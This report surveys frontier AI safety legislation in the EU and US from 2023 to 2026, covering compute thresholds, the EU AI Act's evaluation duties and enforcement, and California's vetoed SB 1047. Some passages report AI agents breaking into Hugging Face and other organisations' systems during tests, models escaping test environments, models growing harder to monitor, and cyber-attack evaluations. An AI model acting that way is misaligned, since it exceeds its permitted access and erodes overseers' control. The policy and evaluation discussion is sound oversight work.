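# AI Safety Legislation in the European Union and the United States, 2023 to 2026: What Passed and What Failed

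## The kinds of rule proposed, and how a bill becomes law

Frontier AI legislation regulates the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the few companies that build them. It is separate from the rules on deepfakes, hiring software or data protection because it addresses far larger harms. California's 2025 law, SB 53, covers the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

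Between 2023 and 2026, legislators in the European Union and the United States tried two approaches to the risks of AI. One requires companies to test their models or report on them. The other changes who may build models, how much computing power they may use, or who pays for the harm models cause.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation is

Much of the first approach relies on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on how governments might oversee these models, described how testers define an unwanted behaviour, then use red-teaming (playing the attacker) and other improvised techniques to see whether they can elicit it from the model.

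*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The institute built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", which takes an attacker 32 steps to control fully, starting from reconnaissance. It estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. The institute gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, allowing up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

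The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. Failures are also hard to interpret. The model did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the attempt revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. About a month later the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished the first simulation in six attempts out of ten and the second in three. Any law that attaches consequences to a score has to account for how much the score depends on the testers' budget and the version of the model they tested.

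### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Legislators have had seven main instruments to choose from, which fall into three kinds. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish its safety plan and report incidents, but does not prescribe which tests to run or what must follow from the results. A testing-based rule requires a developer to evaluate a model, have an outsider audit it, or hold back its release depending on the results. A structural rule applies regardless of test results.

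| Instrument | What the developer must do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish how it manages severe risks; report incidents | Disclosure |
| Model testing | Evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities | Testing-based |
| Independent audit | Let an outside body check its safety practices | Testing-based |
| Release gate | Hold back a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Testing-based |
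| Liability | Pay for harm that the model causes | Structural |
| Licence | Get permission before building or releasing | Structural |
| Compute limit or ban | Stay under a set amount of computing power, or not build at all | Structural |

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of the lightest kind of rule. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Each company writes its own framework, so the duty is about as demanding as the company makes it. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* goes a step further and requires providers to evaluate models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

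*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, describes the act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company complies with its obligations rather than whether the model is dangerous, so a company with an undemanding plan could presumably pass.

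A release gate is a legal bar on releasing a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Critical harm, a term also used in California's earlier bill SB 1047, means mass casualties or very large damage that a model causes or enables. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from deploying a model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. It requires only participation, so a model could do badly in the tests and still be deployed.

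Liability rules let a developer release what it likes but make it pay for harm afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), another law firm's survey, lists two bills that would create a right to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Some liability proposals include a safe harbour, which protects a company that meets stated conditions. Liability's place in the order is debatable, because a company that expects no accidents may mind it less than a yearly audit.

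A licensing rule forbids anyone to build or release AI without permission. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Commerce Department would license the organisations that assess the largest developers, but the developers themselves would not need a licence.

The strictest proposals are limits and bans. Senator Bernie Sanders's US Senate bill of March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress had enacted AI safeguards. A summary from his office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a stronger measure by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish violations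 with up to 20 years in prison. This ban would also require testing, because the agency would have to find out which systems have the forbidden abilities.

Most bills combine several kinds of rule. An earlier print of the RAISE bill, on the New York State Senate's website, included a published safety plan, test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, a yearly audit, a release gate, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, was also a mixture, as is the FRONTIER Act, which combines published frameworks and audits with an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model. When such a bill fails, nobody can tell from the vote or veto alone which clause made it fail.

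### Compute thresholds

Each of these rules has to define which models it covers. Most legislators have used a compute threshold, which applies the law to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). A frontier developer is a company that trains models above that threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required reporting above 10^26, and SB 53, the RAISE bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill use the same figure.

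*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the size of these thresholds with the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 would take about 53,000 of them running for a week, and 10^26 would take ten times as many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26, well over both.

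Developers often do not publish how much compute they used to train a model. When Epoch has to infer the amount from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it could not confidently say whether another 22 were above that level.

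Heim and Koessler defend counting training operations, though the measure is crude, because a company can estimate the number before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it roughly tracks capability. They do not claim that it measures danger. They think a threshold should serve as an "initial filter" to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then determine what safeguards a model needs. Mythos Preview's results support this view. The newer version doubled its success rate on the first simulation, a change that a count of operations would be a poor way to catch.

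They also argued against counting the compute used in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main training run and developers repeat it many times. California's SB 53 does count the compute used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26, so no known model had reached the threshold when Biden signed his order. Epoch's median projection was around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, though its scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80. Some legislators use a financial test to limit which developers are covered. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500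 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, though Heim and Koessler leave open which way thresholds should move. One reason to lower them is that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

A threshold can also set a maximum. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a limit of 10^27 operations on any training run, with registration above 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four give figures, with hard limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. GPT-4's training run would have exceeded the two lowest limits.

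### Four routes to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, each adopt their own position. Negotiators from all three bodies then meet in closed talks known as trilogues to agree on one text, which Parliament and Council must both approve. No president can veto the result, but the Commission can withdraw a proposal that has stalled. A regulation such as the AI Act then applies directly in every member state.

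A California bill must pass both houses of the legislature, the Senate and the Assembly. If the second house changes it, the first must agree to the changes. For example, according to a California Legislature analysis, the Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025 to add the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the core of the law. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but legislators rarely do.

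The process in New York is much the same, except that the governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to change it afterwards. The legislature passes those changes as a separate act, called a chapter amendment, so the final law may differ from the bill both houses first passed.

Washington is the hardest of the four places to pass a law. The House or Senate refers a new bill to a committee, and most bills end there without a vote. In the Senate, ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a bare majority is seldom enough. Senators can reach that threshold quickly, as on 9 November 2026, when they voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes data-centre provisions. Amendments and final passage are still ahead for that bill. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president can veto it. Bills lapse if they have not become law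 when a two-year Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress while a Republican holds the White House. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated in August, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate deepfakes, though the firm cautions that it tracks only selected topics.

### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal ceiling displaces stricter state laws along with weaker ones, so a mild federal statute could leave the country with less regulation than it had before. Under a federal floor, states can still set stricter rules, and only weaker state laws are displaced. States can also preempt local laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois act reserves AI regulation to the state, which prevents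 cities and counties from regulating it themselves.

California lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule, provided state officials have found that rule at least roughly as strict. Unlike federal preemption, this arrangement is the state's own choice, and the state can revoke it. Federal preemption matters more now that states have copied one another's laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard, since the developers operate in all three.

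### The evidence, and three cautions

Several kinds of evidence help show which of these rules can pass, but each has its own weakness. A bill's history shows where it stopped, and a veto message may add the governor's stated reasons. Court rulings show what companies already have to pay for under existing law. Bill counts measure legislators' interest, but introducing a bill takes a member little effort. Polls and elections record what voters want, but often combine two subjects. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the poll doesn't show how many were thinking of dangerous models and how many of electricity bills. Spending records show who paid for lobbying and campaigns, but not what effect the money had. The arguments that legislators give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

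The first caution is that there are few cases. Illinois was only the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, and its law closely resembles the other two, so the three are closer to one case than to three independent ones.

Second, some ideas never became bills. The ceilings on training compute described above come from papers, so no legislature has rejected them. It can also be hard to tell whether a proposal had become a bill by a given date. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office still called the ban on artificial superintelligence "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Crowell & Moring report that both sponsors introduced it that month.

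Finally, this report counts a bill as passed even if its supporters weakened it to get it through. New York's RAISE Act therefore counts as passed, although the final law lacks the release gate that both houses approved in June 2025. The revision also widened the bill's reach by removing a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

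## The European Union's duty to evaluate the most capable models

The European Union kept its requirement that developers evaluate the most capable models, despite pressure from the governments of its three largest economies, whereas New York dropped its release gate. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

### How the duty survived the negotiations

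The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by its use. Software that ranks job applicants would face strict rules, but the proposal contained almost nothing about the general-purpose models that such software now often runs on. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Parliament adopted a position that put duties on the developers of those models.

In November 2023, in the last weeks of the trilogues, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the underlying models. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI and to leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and there would be no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies trying to catch up with the American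 developers, and the three governments argued that untested rules would hold back innovation.

Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules. The compromise of 9 December 2023 required some documentation for every general-purpose model, but evaluation only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4 was then one of very few models above that threshold. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council gave final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

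The three governments failed to stop the duty from becoming binding, but they got much of what they wanted on how companies would meet it, since the Act lets companies use a code of practice to show that they comply. The duty probably passed partly because it applied to only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American, and because it was one chapter of a much larger law that few negotiators wanted to lose before the European elections of June 2024.

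### From the compute count to the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language. The threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, which the Commission is reviewing. A provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and its preliminary guidance on AI agents notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for such a designation.

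Article 55 of the EU AI Act then imposes four duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, and document the tests.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

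Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers that publish a model under an open licence are not exempt from these four duties.

Companies do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Act does not specify which tests they must run or what score is too dangerous. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Only its safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk; the other two cover transparency and copyright. A company that signs the Code can use it to show compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard. A company that does not sign must prove compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses.

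The Code goes further than the Act on outside testing. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as an earlier reference model, or safer, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. A company that finds none must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model, including its release, only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable.

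Commission officials sometimes describe the duty as stronger than the Act's text makes it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 does not mention outside experts, and the Act's preamble allows "internal or independent external testing". The obligation must therefore come from the Code, or from the view that outside testing is now part of the state of the art. A company that has not signed the Code could contest that view in court.

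Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories of the Code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI, which objected to the copyright rules, signed only one of the three chapters, the one on safety and security, which includes the commitments on dangerous capabilities.

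Some legislators thought the drafters had already conceded too much. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen about the Code's third draft. They objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". A drawback of settling the details in a code is that Parliament does not vote on the text and cannot amend it.

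### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers over model providers began. It amends the Act to delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which the 2021 proposal had set out to regulate. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing for businesses, systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit checks and policing have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts has until 2 August 2028.

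The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but did not change the evaluation duty or the date its enforcement starts. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors. Both problems affected frontier models less, because the Code was available in place of a standard and the Commission supervises the developers itself. The number of companies affected may also have mattered, since the high-risk rules reach employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe, while Article 55 reaches a few AI developers.

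The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority over AI systems built by the maker of the underlying model, a category that would include ChatGPT. The Office can now inspect companies and impose recurring penalty payments. The inspection powers concern AI systems, and the Commission still relies on the Act's original powers to investigate a model itself.

### The powers in force since August 2026

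Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, and the provider must supply it. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office must first consult the board of member-state representatives.

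*Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted on 20 July, extends this access to the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may get all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider cannot learn the tests and prepare for them. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contract they have had with a provider in the previous 12 months.

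Article 93 then allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. Under the July rules, the Commission can also issue an interim order to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This power to block a release depends on evidence of a breach, not on a test that every model must pass.

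Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros, more than twenty times the highest penalty in the early print of New York's RAISE bill. Below a turnover of 500 million euros, the 15 million euro limit applies, so a company with a turnover of 100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. These are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Fines do not compensate victims, and the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped them sue.

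### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the later date.

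One group of requests required developers of some of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. The other group asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Press reports that the Commission had questioned over 30 companies after the summer's security incidents therefore make the safety inquiry seem larger than it was.

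Sources also disagree on whether the companies had to answer. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Act uses similar wording for one kind of request about AI systems, and Mondaq explains that answering those is voluntary, although a misleading answer can bring a fine. Article 91, which governs requests about models, makes an answer compulsory, but it is unclear when failing to reply becomes punishable. Euractiv reports that the Commission would have to send another request before it could fine a company for not replying, whereas *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes refusal as an offence in itself. The companies did reply, so nobody has had to settle the question.

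The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models entered three organisations' systems. Virkkunen said on her visit to Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies specific questions on 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* places the Commission's approach in October, so there may have been an earlier round. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

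KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies' answers arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no model evaluations or fines under these rules.

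Any case would begin with a dispute over whether the Act covers the incidents, because they took place during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, a phrase that would mean little if development were wholly exempt. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it. Companies have a stronger defence for an unreleased model, and a court might accept it.

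Politics could also slow a case down. Donald Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and both likely defendants are American. The Commission still fined Google a total of 890 million euros in July 2026 under another law, the Digital Markets Act (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

### Whether the duties rest on the companies' word

In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, the letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

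A company ordinarily calculates its own training compute and notifies the Commission if the total is high enough. It then runs its own tests, chooses its outside evaluators, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its own incidents. Outside estimates of training compute are often too uncertain to show that a company has failed to notify.

Incident reporting has the same weakness. Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the first incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By November, Virkkunen had admitted that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. If she is right, a duty to report would miss some incidents even when companies are honest.

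The criticism is less accurate as a description of the law. With access to a model's weights and the right to switch off logging, the Commission could repeat a company's tests and run others that the company had never seen. It can fine a company 3% of its turnover for a false answer. This gives companies a reason to report accurately even if the Commission seldom checks, as long as they believe it might.

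Before August 2026, the Commission had few means of checking the most capable models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview with Anthropic's agreement, although it has no comparable legal power over developers. The EU now has the stronger legal position, so it can no longer blame a company's reluctance if it lacks access.

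The AI Office's remaining problem is capacity. In 2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That September, the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing models. It has since invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The questions in the Commission's *Call for participants* include who should qualify as an evaluator, which internal records evaluators should see, and on what grounds a company could delay publication of their findings.

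## California's SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

SB 1047 would have barred companies in advance from releasing a dangerous model in California, which the EU AI Act does not do. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors (in California, the outside groups that propose or promote a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

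### Whom the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

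As with Biden's executive order, no known model was yet large enough for the bill to cover when Newsom vetoed it.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered largely the same dangers as SB 53: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. But it set the damage threshold at $500 million, half of SB 53's figure, and gave no number for mass casualties. It counted cyberattacks only if they targeted critical infrastructure. It also included other harms of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

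### What developers had to do

The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to set up protections against theft and misuse, including by the most sophisticated hackers, and a way to shut the model down promptly. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published a model's weights would not have had to shut down copies others had downloaded.

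The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests. If there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, the bill would have prohibited the developer from releasing the model or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without an agency's advance approval, and the attorney general could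 have disputed that judgement in court.

From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The audit would have covered the release gate, so the auditor would have had to judge whether the model was too dangerous to release. The Illinois law of 2026 does not require auditors to make that judgment. A senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting on its own initiative.

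The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power, if they operated clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical speed, a cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it meant to train one. The operator would also have needed the ability to cut the customer off.

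### When the attorney general could sue

The bill would have let the attorney general sue over any violation for an injunction or damages. Civil penalties against a developer would have been available only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its audit without endangering anyone could have faced a court order but not civil penalties.

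The maximum penalty for developers was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. That meant about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model, and about $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. Cluster operators and auditors faced much smaller penalties, starting at $50,000, but these applied whether or not the violation caused harm.

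A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. SB 1047 was a testing-based rule with some liability attached. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the state, even when the model was too small for the other duties to apply.

### What the August amendments removed

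The version the Senate first passed was stricter. In March, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described a new state body to oversee the development of these models. By summer the industry was objecting loudly, and Wiener rewrote much of the bill on 15 August. The European Audiovisual Observatory attributes the changes to industry advice, as does the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Nathan Calvin listed the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

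| Subject | Before 15 August | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board |
| Civil penalties on developers | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| False statements of compliance | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
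| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent spending floor | No duties below $10 million |
| Shutdown and deletion | Named as court remedies | No longer named |
| Prices | Uniform price schedule for developers and cloud providers | Requirement dropped |

The change from assurance to care matters because reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. A company meets it by behaving as a sensible company would, so a careful developer could escape liability for a harm that nobody foresaw. The limit on penalties probably weakened the bill more, since it left the state with little except injunctions to enforce the duties before any harm occurred.

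Wiener also strengthened a few provisions. Companies would now have to publish their protocols and audit reports, which previously would have gone only to the new Division. Auditors would face binding rules and penalties for lying. He narrowed the exception for public information so that it no longer covered a model that assembled obscure virology papers into instructions only an expert could otherwise have worked out.

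### The votes

The Senate had passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the weaker, amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

Some sources give different vote counts. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 in the Assembly on the evening of the vote. Wiener's press releases gave 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The most likely reason for the differences is that members added or changed votes after the first tally.

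Overriding the veto would have taken the votes of 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The last entry on FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists the veto as awaiting consideration in the Senate.

### The case for the bill

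Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the most cited researchers in AI, Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard. When they wrote on 7 August, before the amendments, they already considered the bill mild. It required no licence, let companies assess their own risks and did not impose strict liability, which would have made companies liable for a catastrophe however careful they had been.

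Supporters of SB 1047 responded to critics who called the bill's risks science fiction by arguing that a company that considers the dangers imaginary loses nothing by accepting responsibility for them. But audits and paperwork cost money whether or not the danger is real. Their stronger argument was that the largest developers had already voluntarily promised to take many of the same precautions.

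Elon Musk also supported the bill, according to LAist, as did former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk's company xAI went on to train Grok-3, so the law would have applied to his own firm.

### The case against it

A Reuters report in ThePrint summarises the companies' objections. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and said the bill would create legal uncertainty. Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI, and Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the governor for a veto on 22 August, a week after the amendments, arguing that the bill was premature and duplicated federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

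Two researchers disagreed with Bengio and Hinton. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that developers would stop sharing their models openly if they had to answer for what others did with them, and that universities, which depend on open models, would suffer most. The final text partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and by excusing developers whose model had not materially contributed to the harm. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, thought that legislators should regulate applications rather than models. He compared a model to an electric motor, whose maker cannot know whether a buyer will put it in a blender or a bomb.

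Some of Newsom's fellow California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Eight wrote to him on 15 August, and the next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Two of the eight, Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, read the amended version and still asked Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, to stop it (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

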